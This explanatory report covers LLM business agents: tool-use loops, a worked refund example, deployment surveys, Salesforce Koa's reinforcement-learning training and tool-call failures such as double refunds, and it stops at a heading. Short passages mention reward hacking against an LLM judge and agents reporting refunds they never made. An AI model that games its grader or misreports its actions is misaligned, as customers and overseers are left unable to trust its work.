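# Large language models as agents in business: tool use, reliability and how to test fitness for deployment

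## What an enterprise agent is and what businesses ask of it

An enterprise agent is a software system in which a large language model does work for a business by using the business's own programs and records. For example, a shop's agent can look up an order, cancel it and refund the customer, rather than just explain the refund policy as a chatbot would. Companies use agents to process insurance claims, diagnose software faults, answer questions from staff and deal with customers, mostly hoping to save working hours. Whether an agent is safe to deploy depends a good deal on the ordinary software around the language model.

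### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Refund" may be a single token, while a long order number usually takes several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers, and they don't change during ordinary use.

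The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, counting both its input and its reply. Using the model does not change its weights, so the window must contain all the details specific to a case, such as the customer's earlier messages, the state of the order and the rules that apply. If a detail is missing, any output that depends on it is a guess.

A language model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, does the rest. The harness supplies the instructions and checks the model's output for tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, for instance "look up order" with an order number. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action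 and observing the outcome. An agent is a language model that runs in this loop until the task ends. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives much the same definition and adds that the code for the loop is often simple.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online retailer that order 4817, a coffee machine for $89, was a mistake, and asks the shop to cancel it and refund the money. The retailer has given its agent four tools. They look up an order, search the company rules (the retailer's written rules on what the agent may and must do), cancel an order and issue a refund. A successful run goes like this:

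1. The harness assembles the first input. It contains the retailer's standing instructions, a schema for each tool (a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and permitted arguments) and the customer's message.
2. The model replies with a tool call to look up order 4817. The harness runs the lookup and appends the result: one coffee machine, $89, a card payment, no shipment yet.
3. The model calls the rule search. This is retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and putting what turns up into the model's input. It brings back a paragraph under which customers may cancel any order before it ships and get the full price back on the same card.
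4. The model calls the cancellation tool, and the order system confirms.
5. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The payment system returns a confirmation number.
6. The model writes a short message to the customer and requests no further tool. The harness sends the message and, with no call left to run, stops.

The full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called the trajectory. It contains five calls to the model and four to the retailer's software. Only steps 4 and 5 changed the retailer's records. If the model had skipped step 5 and still written that the refund was on its way, the message would have read just as well, but the customer would not have received the money.

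### Fixed workflows and agents

A programmer could automate the same refund without letting the model choose any of the steps. The code would use the model to sort the incoming message into one of a few categories, then fetch the order, check whether it had shipped, cancel it, pay the refund, and use the model again to write the email. Anthropic's main distinction is between workflows like this one, in which code written in advance directs the models and tools, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

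A workflow and an agent behave alike until something unexpected happens. Suppose the parcel leaves the warehouse between the lookup and the cancellation, so the cancellation tool returns an error. A workflow handles that error only if its programmer provided for it. An agent receives the error as its next input and can then check the rules on returns. It can also make a mistake, such as refunding a machine that is still on its way to the customer.

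Anthropic advises companies to start with the simplest design that works, often a single model call with retrieval, and to keep agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, because agents cost more, take longer and can compound errors. If each step goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step run goes right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and a fifty-step run only about 36%. Real runs don't follow this formula closely, since an agent can sometimes recover from a failed call and one early misreading can spoil everything after it. But the formula does explain why developers worry about long runs. They commonly set a maximum number of steps, after which the harness stops the run even if the task is unfinished.

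Scripting an agent too tightly also causes problems. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports a caution from Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft that a workflow that prescribes every step cannot handle situations its developers did not foresee. Lyft sends fraud and safety cases to people, and otherwise lets the agent decide some of how it works through a case. The same approach seems right for the refund, because the retailer has strong reasons to restrict what the agent can do with money and much weaker ones to dictate the order in which it looks things up.

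Businesses use the word "agent" for both designs and everything between them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, includes a five-level scale that runs from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Respondents to any survey about "agents" may therefore be describing quite different systems.

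### What a business needs from an agent

A retailer that uses an agent on real orders has six requirements. First, the agent must cancel the right order and refund the right amount, whatever it tells the customer at the end. Second, it must use the company's own data, because public training text does not show whether order 4817 has shipped. Third, its results must be repeatable, so that two customers with the same case get the same answer. Randomness in choosing tokens makes this harder, and pass^k, a measure introduced later, quantifies repeatability. Fourth, the agent must be fast enough for the waiting customer and cheap enough for the retailer, who will compare its cost with an employee's wages. Fifth, its mistakes must do limited damage, so an agent that handles $89 refunds should not be able to issue one for $89,000. Sixth, the retailer needs evidence before release that the agent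 meets the other five requirements, because after release its errors affect real orders.

### How companies built agents in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies build and check agents that real users depend on. Between April and November 2025, the researchers carried out 20 case studies, interviewing the engineers behind each system for 30 to 90 minutes. They also ran a 47-question online survey, which received 306 valid responses from people who build agents. The main results are based on the 20 case studies and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot ("deployed agents"). Every survey question was optional, so figures from the survey are often based on far fewer than 86 answers.

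| Finding in Pan and colleagues | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| The team uses an off-the-shelf model and does not train it further | 70% | 14 of 20 cases |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
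| The team evaluates the agent without a benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 cases |
| Users can wait minutes or longer for a response | 66% | 53 survey answers |

The refund run above would fit within ten steps, as would many routine office tasks, but these teams also chose to keep runs short. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance system, for example, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the agent decides how to proceed only within each stage. By Anthropic's definitions, most of these systems are workflows with agents inside them. The teams told the interviewers that they deliberately gave up capability to keep the system controllable.

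They gave a similar reason for not training the models further. Such training takes a lot of effort, and the team has to repeat it when the provider releases a new version. Most preferred to write better instructions for a model they could replace.

The figure for delay is reasonable because a job that takes an agent five minutes may take an employee ten times as long, and the employee has other things to do. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. The other five needed to respond in real time. They included voice agents, whose developers named delay as their main difficulty. Our retailer could need either kind of system, since a customer who sends an email will hardly notice a three-minute wait, but one in a chat window will probably leave.

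The survey answers suggest that about three quarters of deployed systems use human evaluation, perhaps alongside other methods. The paper's abstract gives 74% as the share that depends "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52% selected an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work. With 31 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

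For a business that wants evidence before release, the most worrying finding is that three quarters of the teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with the expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the system. All of these can give good evidence, but most of it arrives after real users have used the agent. The teams' reasons were that public data hardly exist in regulated fields and that customers' set-ups differ too much for a shared test to mean much. Five teams had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

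According to Pan and colleagues, agents reached production despite such thin testing because teams kept the consequences of failure small. Some agents could only read and recommend. Many served the company's own employees, who were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems and could catch an error before it reached a customer. Reliability was still the chief difficulty, with 38% of 29 respondents ranking the category that contains it as their top challenge.

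Pan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample. The teams they interviewed work mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and whether a team agreed to talk depended on its company's policy. The researchers distributed the survey through their own events and professional networks. They offer the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners deploy agents and advise against reading them as fixed rates. They report what the builders told them and did not audit any of the systems.

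The analysis of deployed systems shows what they have in common, but the study doesn't claim that those features explain why they survived. Agents that companies abandoned may also have had short runs and human checkers. When the researchers include prototypes and research systems, the permitted number of steps goes up, and they infer that developers reduce autonomy on the way to production. That is plausible, but they compared different systems at one time and did not follow the same agent from prototype to release.

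### Autonomy in 2026

The interviews ended in November 2025, and the teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. Much stronger models have come out since. Nobody appears to have asked a comparable sample the same questions in 2026, so it is unknown whether the 68% has changed. The available evidence suggests that people now delegate larger tasks to agents, especially in software, and that a person still approves the work in most other business processes.

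The clearest growth is in coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell back a little. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the increase was confined to an extreme group of users and tasks. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. It seems that they had moved from approving every action to watching the agent as it worked.

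A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each user instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. That average describes programmers working at the keyboard, so it is not comparable to the ten steps in Pan and colleagues, which are how far builders let a deployed system run before a person steps in. In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those on how to do it.

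OpenAI's records also show rapid growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of the year. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6% and notes that a model estimated the times. The agent may finish such a task in minutes, and a person may check it straight afterwards. Outside OpenAI, the typical user still used Codex only occasionally, and 67.4% of users in organisations never had two agents running at once during the week in question. Both vendors profit from the growth they describe, though they have also published medians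 that show modest use.

The best figures for business processes outside software come from Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the refund agent does this at the end of every run. Claude classified the calls without access to any later review in customers' own systems, so the true share with human involvement may be higher. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, while customer service and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent, so the retailer can learn little from the sample about its own case.

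Interviews give a similar picture. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their software development. Seven companies used nothing more advanced than assistants in production. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review and required a person to verify the output. One ran several agents together, also with people judging the results. Four of the twelve were experimenting with more advanced uses than they trusted in production. According to the researchers, they held back because the agents lacked company knowledge and nobody had an automatic way to check that an output was what the company wanted.

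Some companies may have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat, from July and August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share that let agents change live systems without human review, or were building towards it, fell from 75% to 56%, while the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. I doubt that the market moved so far in a month, because the surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers and the August group contained more people with the final say on purchases, although the fall also appears among those people alone. A more reliable result may be that 61% of the August respondents who test before deployment had, within the past year, seen an agent or other model-based feature pass its tests and then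 fail in front of customers.

More agents do not necessarily mean less supervision, either. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that the share of organisations deploying agents held about level in the second quarter, at 53% compared with 55% before, while the share coordinating several agents across workflows doubled to 18%. The Singaporean bank DBS goes further than most of these organisations. According to Lorica, it uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and bank staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

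## How models are trained for agent work

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do not train their models, so a model's skill with tools usually comes from its vendor. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which gives it little practice at deciding whether to cancel an order or refund it first. Vendors add that practice in a later phase called post-training. "Agent-optimised" has no agreed technical definition, but it usually means that the vendor devoted part of post-training to tool use. The vendor may train the model on examples of good runs (supervised training), let it attempt tasks in a simulated workplace and score the results (reinforcement learning), or do both.

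### Learning from example runs

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, was early to use the label "agent-optimised". Its paper *Command A* (2025) applies the label to a model with 111 billion weights. Each tool-use example used to train the model contains a user's request, the available tools, reasoning about which tools to use and how to fill in their arguments, the calls and their results, and a final answer that cites those results. Trained annotators wrote some of the examples, and colleagues reviewed them several times. Language models generated others, and LLM judges screened them. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce an example's response when given its input. After training on enough runs like the one for order 4817, a model will usually search the company rules after looking up an order.

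Cohere then had at least three annotators vote on each comparison between alternative responses, and trained the model towards the preferred ones. All of this used existing responses. The model did not act and see the results, so it had little chance to learn from its own mistakes.

On τ-bench, which tests models with simulated customers and is described in a later section, Command A scored 51.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 51.2%. According to Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026), its successor, Command A+, scores 85% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of the test, where the company's previous reasoning model scored 37%. Cohere released Command A for non-commercial use only, but Command A+ has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets businesses use and modify it. Cohere calls Command A+ the last model in the Command A family.

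### From a specification to a simulated customer

*Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, used reinforcement learning to train Koa, a model for business agents. Salesforce started from Nemotron-3-Super-120B, an Nvidia model whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia had already used reinforcement learning on that model, so Koa's results show what a further round adds.

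The process starts with an agent specification, which a business on Salesforce's platform may already have. Developers there can write one in a language called Agent Script. The specification contains a router that sorts requests by topic, a subagent for each topic, the actions each subagent may take, and written instructions. Our retailer's router might send "cancel my coffee machine" to an orders subagent, which has the lookup, cancellation and refund tools, and send a complaint about a leak to a repairs subagent.

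Software turns the specification into a typed workflow graph, meaning one that records what kind of value each argument takes. For example, a refund amount must be a number. The graph also records which data each tool changes, when one subagent hands over to another and when the conversation ends. This is enough to simulate the retailer's systems, including how a cancellation changes an order's status.

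The next step adds simulated customers, each with a scenario that sets what they need and a persona that sets how they behave, including how readily they escalate a complaint or accept that the matter is settled. Some training examples start with the customer's opening request, while others start partway through a conversation so that the model also practises decisions that come late in a run. From there the model writes all its own messages and tool calls, and the simulation responds to them. The model sees only the tools of the active subagent, and a call outside that subagent's scope returns an error.

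Chen and colleagues also describe exercises in which the simulation withholds a tool that the customer's request requires. The model then has to explain the limitation or ask for information, and it receives no reward if it changes a record prematurely. This skill is useful to a retailer because an agent that cannot issue a refund should tell the customer so and leave the order unchanged until someone can issue it.

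Koa went through this training in two stages. The first used public tool descriptions and fictional workflows in customer support, healthcare administration, real estate and office work. The second used the specifications and tool schemas of Salesforce's production agents, but the conversations were still simulated.

### Scoring a conversation

Before a conversation begins, software writes the customer's need as a numbered list of sub-questions. Afterwards a language model acting as judge marks each one as resolved or not. The reward R is

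R = 0 if the model made the same tool call twice in a row; otherwise R = resolved sub-questions ÷ all sub-questions.

If a sub-question depends on the customer's own data, the judge may count it as resolved only when the answer is based on a successful call to a relevant tool. A correct guess that the order has not shipped should therefore get no reward. The simulated office needs no judge. The reward there is 1 if the model's actions leave the records in the same state as a reference solution does, and 0 otherwise.

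Koa's training uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn these rewards into changes in the weights. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the model. The model produces a small group of complete conversations from the same starting point, and the software compares each conversation's reward with the average of the others. Training then makes everything the model wrote in a conversation slightly more probable if its reward was above that average, or slightly less probable if it was below.

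Suppose the refund task has four sub-questions: whether the order has shipped, whether the shop has cancelled it, whether the shop has paid the refund, and how long a card refund takes. A group of four conversations might score as follows.

| What the model does | Resolved | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order, cancels it, refunds it and explains the delay | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.42 | +0.58 |
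| Does the same but never calls the refund tool | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Looks up the order and explains the delay, but changes nothing | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Does everything but looks up the order twice in a row | 4 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

Koa's version then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the other rewards and caps the result. If every conversation in a group earns the same reward, the group gives no information, so the software discards it and draws another.

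Training makes the second conversation in the table more likely, even though the customer doesn't get the money, because it scored above its group's low average. Training raises the probability of the complete run by more, so over many groups the complete run should become the most common, provided the model sometimes produces it. The fourth conversation gets no credit because it included a harmless extra lookup. The rule against duplicate calls makes more sense for the refund tool, where a second call might pay the customer twice. For lookups, it would also penalise an agent for sensibly retrying one that had timed out.

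Chen and colleagues chose reinforcement learning after trying supervised training on the same base model. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a public test of function calling that the next section covers, supervised training left accuracy nearly unchanged (54.1% before, 53.3% after), while the first stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 59.5%. On a Salesforce test made up mostly of single-turn requests, supervised training did slightly better. The comparison is a little unfair to supervised training, because the team used different data for it and kept the changes to the weights very small to protect the base model's existing skills. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*, reports a Salesforce executive as saying that the company combined supervised training with reinforcement learning, whereas Chen and colleagues describe applying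 reinforcement learning directly to Nvidia's model.

### One model as customer, software and judge

In the simulated conversations, a smaller Nvidia model with about 30 billion weights plays the customer, makes up tool results where no working system exists, and judges the finished conversation. Chen and colleagues call it a frozen helper because its weights stay fixed during training. Koa is therefore trained with the same simulated customers and the same standard of judgment throughout.

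This arrangement is cheap, but it can reinforce mistakes. Suppose the model in training requests an $890 refund on the $89 coffee machine. A real payment system would probably reject the request, but the helper, simulating that system, might confirm it. Then, as the judge, the helper would find a successful refund call in the transcript and mark the sub-question as resolved, and GRPO would make the wrong call more likely. A separate judge model might catch the error, but a single model that misses it as the simulator is likely to miss it again as the judge. The model in training may also learn phrases that earn a high score from the judge without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

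Language models can be poor judges of agents. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to check each action of a customer-service agent before the agent carried it out. The researchers labelled roughly 70% of the actions correct, but GPT-4.1 flagged about two thirds of those as faulty. The agent's average success rate fell from 31.7% without the checker to 22.8% with it. Koa's helper has an easier job because it sees the whole conversation before judging, so its error rate could be much lower, but Chen and colleagues publish no comparison of its verdicts with human ones.

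As precautions, a missing or malformed verdict counts as unresolved, the simulated office does not use the helper, and the tests of the finished model do not rely on it. If the helper had badly distorted the training, those tests should show it.

### Koa's results on 97 tasks

The main test is CRMAgentBench, a set of 97 tasks for five agents that handle customer service, store management, field service, marketing and sales development. A language model plays the customer from a script, and the tools read and write a mock database. A task counts as solved only if it passes every check, including those on the actions taken, the arguments, the resulting records, the reply and the avoidance of forbidden actions. The percentages below come from Chen and colleagues, and the task counts are calculated from those percentages.

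| Model | Task success rate | Tasks solved, of 97 | Customer service tasks solved, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 88 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 88 | 12 |
| Koa (8-bit) | 87% | 84 | 10 |
| Nemotron-Ultra-550B | 87% | 84 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 80 | 10 |
| Koa's untuned base | 79% | 77 | 10 |

Chen and colleagues describe Koa as "clearly above" GPT-4.1. The rounded scores differ by five percentage points, which would be about five tasks, but the counts show a gap of only four. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that such agents do, the standard error of the difference is

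√(0.866 × 0.134 ÷ 97 + 0.825 × 0.175 ÷ 97) ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 percentage points. That is larger than the difference itself, which is 4.1 points before rounding. A 95% interval runs from about 6 points in GPT-4.1's favour to 14 in Koa's.

This formula treats the two scores as separate samples, but both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. Across the five agents, Koa solved a net six more tasks in store management and field service, and GPT-4.1 solved a net two more in sales development, so the models disagreed on at least eight tasks. Even if those were the only disagreements, eight coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to two about 29% of the time. The benchmark does not establish that Koa is better than GPT-4.1, or that GPT-5.5, which solved four more tasks, is better than Koa.

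The seven-task gain over the base model is more promising. However, the published totals don't show whether Koa solved everything the base model solved plus seven more tasks, which would be unlikely to happen by chance, or gained 15 tasks and lost eight, which chance could easily explain. The retailer should also look at where the gain occurred. It consisted of four tasks in field service, two in store management and one in marketing. In customer service, Koa solved ten of 13 tasks, the same number as before the training.

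Wheatley reports from the launch that Koa matched or beat several leading general models on CRM tasks with "three times fewer errors". On CRMAgentBench, Koa failed 13 tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 17 and GPT-5.5 failed nine.

### Production calls and 8-bit serving

A second test uses individual tool calls for Salesforce's own agents. People labelled the correct answers. Chen and colleagues call the result their most decisive, because the test compares versions of the same model before and after each stage of training. The base model got both the tool and its arguments right in 81.9% of calls. Training on public data raised that to 82.5%, and training on Salesforce's specifications raised it to 84.2%.

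The paper does not give the number of calls, but the scores are consistent with about 349. If that is right, the Salesforce stage added six correct calls, a gain of 1.7 points with a standard error of about 2.8 (again treating the scores as separate samples). Success on a companion set of synthetic calls stayed at 84.5%. The model trained on Salesforce's specifications also had more training in total, so the gain, if real, may come partly from the extra training. Training another version on public data for the same extra time would have tested this.

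Koa's lead over GPT-5.5 on the human-labelled calls is larger, at 84.8% to 78.8% for the deployed version. The untuned base model already had half of that lead before Salesforce trained it. On the synthetic calls, GPT-5.5 leads Koa by 90.2% to 84.7%. GPT-5.5 chose the right tool slightly more often than Koa on both sets and did worse only on the arguments in the human-labelled set. Salesforce's conventions for filling in arguments may be hard to guess from outside, in which case better schemas or instructions might narrow the gap.

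The deployed Koa stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory that the weights take up, from about 240 gigabytes to 120, but introduces some rounding. Overall scores hardly changed, going from 69.7% to 69.3% on τ²-bench and from 64.3% to 63.9% on BFCL. Scores in individual categories changed more. Multi-turn accuracy on BFCL fell from 57.5% to 53.5%, while the score on τ²-bench's retail tasks rose from 77.9% to 83.3%. Some of this movement is probably chance, since rounding adds no knowledge of retail. On the human-labelled calls, the rounded model appeared to choose the right tool about six more times, which equals the number of calls that the whole Salesforce stage added to full success. A company that serves a compressed model should therefore test the compressed version on its own tasks, since accuracy can drop in the category it needs even when the average barely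 changes.

### A specialised model or a general one

The best reason to run a specialised open model is control. Nordqvist (2026), in *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model built on Nvidia's Nemotron*, points out that Salesforce now has a model that it hosts itself. It can decide when the weights change, so an agent that passed its tests in March can still run on the same model in June. Privacy is a related reason. According to Wheatley, customer data stays within Salesforce's environment when Koa processes it. A company with stricter requirements can keep everything on its own machines. Command A+ needs as few as two Nvidia H100 processors, and Salesforce offers agents based on Nemotron models for regulated and on-premises use.

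Whether hosting a model is cheaper than using a vendor's depends on volume. A company that hosts a model pays for the processors even when no customers are writing in, while one that uses a vendor's model generally pays for the tokens it uses. Hosting can be cheaper for a business that keeps its processors busy all day, but a retailer with a few hundred cancellations a week would probably pay more for it. Chen and colleagues mention cost among the reasons for building Koa but give no cost per task for it or its competitors.

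General models are more capable, especially on work outside the specialised model's training. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.5 averaged 84.0% and Koa 69.3%, and on the telecom tasks they scored 95.8% and 59.2%. These figures understate the gap between Koa and the best general models, because GPT-5.5 was no longer the strongest when the paper appeared in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) puts Command A+ level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and just above Koa's base. By September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first in Artificial Analysis' general index.

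Specialised training can also damage other skills. Saeidi and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, on successful runs of retail tasks. Its success rate on retail tasks rose from 7% to 28%, but on airline tasks it fell from 33% to 14%. A model twice the size improved from 14% to 28% on retail tasks, and its success rate on airline tasks did not fall, though it was only 14% before training. Koa's losses were milder. After the Salesforce stage, its accuracy at recognising when no available tool suited a request fell from 72% to 63% on BFCL, and its written answers on Salesforce's single-turn test also got worse. Both changes are to be expected from a reward that favours acting through tools.

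Repeating the training whenever a better base model comes out is a further cost. Salesforce can reuse its specifications and simulations, which saves much of the labour, but the training used 40 Nvidia B200 processors. A new base model may also bring a larger gain than the specialised training did. Nemotron-Ultra-550B, a much bigger model with no Salesforce training, solved as many CRMAgentBench tasks as Koa. Koa's two stages of training and the 8-bit conversion together changed its τ²-bench average by less than one point, while Cohere's change of model raised its telecom score by 48 points. Customers of a general model also have work to do at each upgrade, because instructions that suited the old version may not suit the new one, but that work is mostly testing.

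The investment may be worthwhile for Salesforce, which can spread the cost over thousands of customers whose agents use similar tools. The retailer has a weaker case and would do better to start with a general model and good instructions, or with an untuned open model if its data must stay on its own machines. Training becomes worth considering when tests show a frequent error that better instructions and clearer tool schemas have not fixed.

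## How a tool call works and where it fails

Training makes a model more likely to request the right refund, but the request is only text. For the customer to get $89 back, the model has to pick the right tool and fill in its arguments correctly, the harness has to check and run the call, and the model has to interpret the result correctly. Some mistakes produce an error message, so the agent can try again, but others go through as ordinary refunds of the wrong amount.

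### From schema to call

The schema that the harness gives the model for the refund tool might look like this, in the common text format JSON:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a cancelled order to the card that paid for it. Call only after cancel_order succeeds.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
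      "reason": {"enum": ["cancelled", "returned", "damaged"]}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"]
  }
}
```

All three arguments are compulsory. The amount must be a whole number of cents, and the reason must be one of three words. The harness can enforce these rules automatically, but the sentence about cancelling first is plain English that only influences the model. To request the refund, the model writes:

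```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "4817", "amount_cents": 8900, "reason": "cancelled"}
}
```

The harness looks up the tool's name, checks the arguments against the schema and runs the retailer's refund function. That function calls the payment provider's API, the interface that other programs use to access its system. The harness then adds the result to the model's input.

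The model can name the wrong tool. If the shop also has a tool called `issue_store_credit`, a call to it may pass every format check, and the customer gets a voucher instead of the money. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists wrong tools and wrong parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

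The model may also invent a tool, such as `refund_order`, that sounds plausible but does not exist. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, attribute this error in small models to naming habits from pre-training. They renamed each tool by giving a model its description, asking 32 times for a suitable name, and keeping the name that had the most near-duplicates among the other answers. Calls to invented tools fell by 80%. On a test with 568 tools, renaming raised the share of cases in which a Llama model with 8 billion weights chose the right tool from 58.1% to 68.6%. Larger models on the same test had more trouble identifying parameters than choosing tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool in 83% of cases but identified the right parameters in only 68%.

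When a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the harness finds no function of that name and returns an error. This is usually less harmful than calling the wrong existing tool, because the harness runs that call.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls. Before picking each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a call that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. If A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token t is

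p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (the sum of p(u) over every token u in A).

Suppose the model has just written `"amount_cents":` and is choosing between four continuations, each a single token for simplicity.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 8900 | 50% | 77% |
| 89 | 15% | 23% |
| A quotation mark, which would start a piece of text | 30% | 0% |
| A dollar sign | 5% | 0% |

Without the constraint, 35% of these calls would break the schema, and the harness would return them to the model for another try. The constraint makes every call valid, but 23% of them refund 89 cents instead of $89. The schema accepts both amounts because both are whole numbers.

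The same method prevents the model from inventing tools if the software also restricts tool names to those on the list. The software should still let the model reply without calling a tool. Otherwise, when a customer asks for something no tool can do, the model will call whichever tool looks closest. The guarantee covers only finished calls, so a call is still broken if the reply reaches its length limit partway through an argument.

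Wrong values need other remedies. In an example from Anthropic, a support ticket's due date is a text field, so the schema accepts both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024", although the ticket system may be able to process only one. Adding a few sample calls to the tool's definition raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests. For refunds, the retailer can also have the harness reject any amount above what the customer paid. It could remove the amount field from the tool for full refunds, since the order system already stores the price.

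### Misread results and false reports

A correct call can still return a misleading answer. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) describes a case on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT support. An agent had to switch to another user's account. It found what appeared to be the right address in the API and received status 200, the web's standard code for success. The switch never took effect because it depended on browser cookies that the agent did not have.

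The refund agent could make a similar mistake if the payment system returns "accepted", meaning that the refund is queued, and the model tells the customer that the money has arrived. A clearer result, such as "queued, not yet paid", would help. The agent may also report a refund that it never requested, which better wording from the payment system cannot prevent. The harness could hold back any message that confirms a refund until it has found the refund in the payment records.

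### A timeout after the money has moved

Sometimes even a faultless model cannot know whether a call worked. Suppose the following happens to order 4817:

1. The harness asks the payment system to refund $89.
2. The payment system records the refund and sends the money.
3. A network fault loses the reply. After ten seconds the harness gives up and tells the model that the call timed out.
4. The model calls the refund tool again.
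5. The payment system treats this as a new request and sends another $89.

The customer now has $178 back for an $89 coffee machine. A rule against retrying would not solve the problem, because the harness gets the same timeout when the first request never arrives, and then the customer would get no refund. The agent could look for an existing refund before trying again, but the payment system may still be processing the first request.

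The usual solution is to make the refund idempotent, which means that requesting it twice has the same effect as requesting it once. The harness creates a unique string for the refund, called an idempotency key, and sends it with every attempt. The payment system saves the key and the refund in one database transaction, so neither can exist without the other. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the saved result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the key is new and the refund goes ahead.

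This works only if both attempts carry the same key. If the harness makes a new key for every tool call, the customer still receives $178. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) has each tool's definition list the fields that make up its key. If the key consists of the order number and the reason, a retry in which the model changes "cancelled" to "returned" pays again. If it consists of the order number alone, the shop can never make two legitimate partial refunds on one order. Using a number that the order system issues for each approved refund as the key would avoid both problems.

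### The Model Context Protocol

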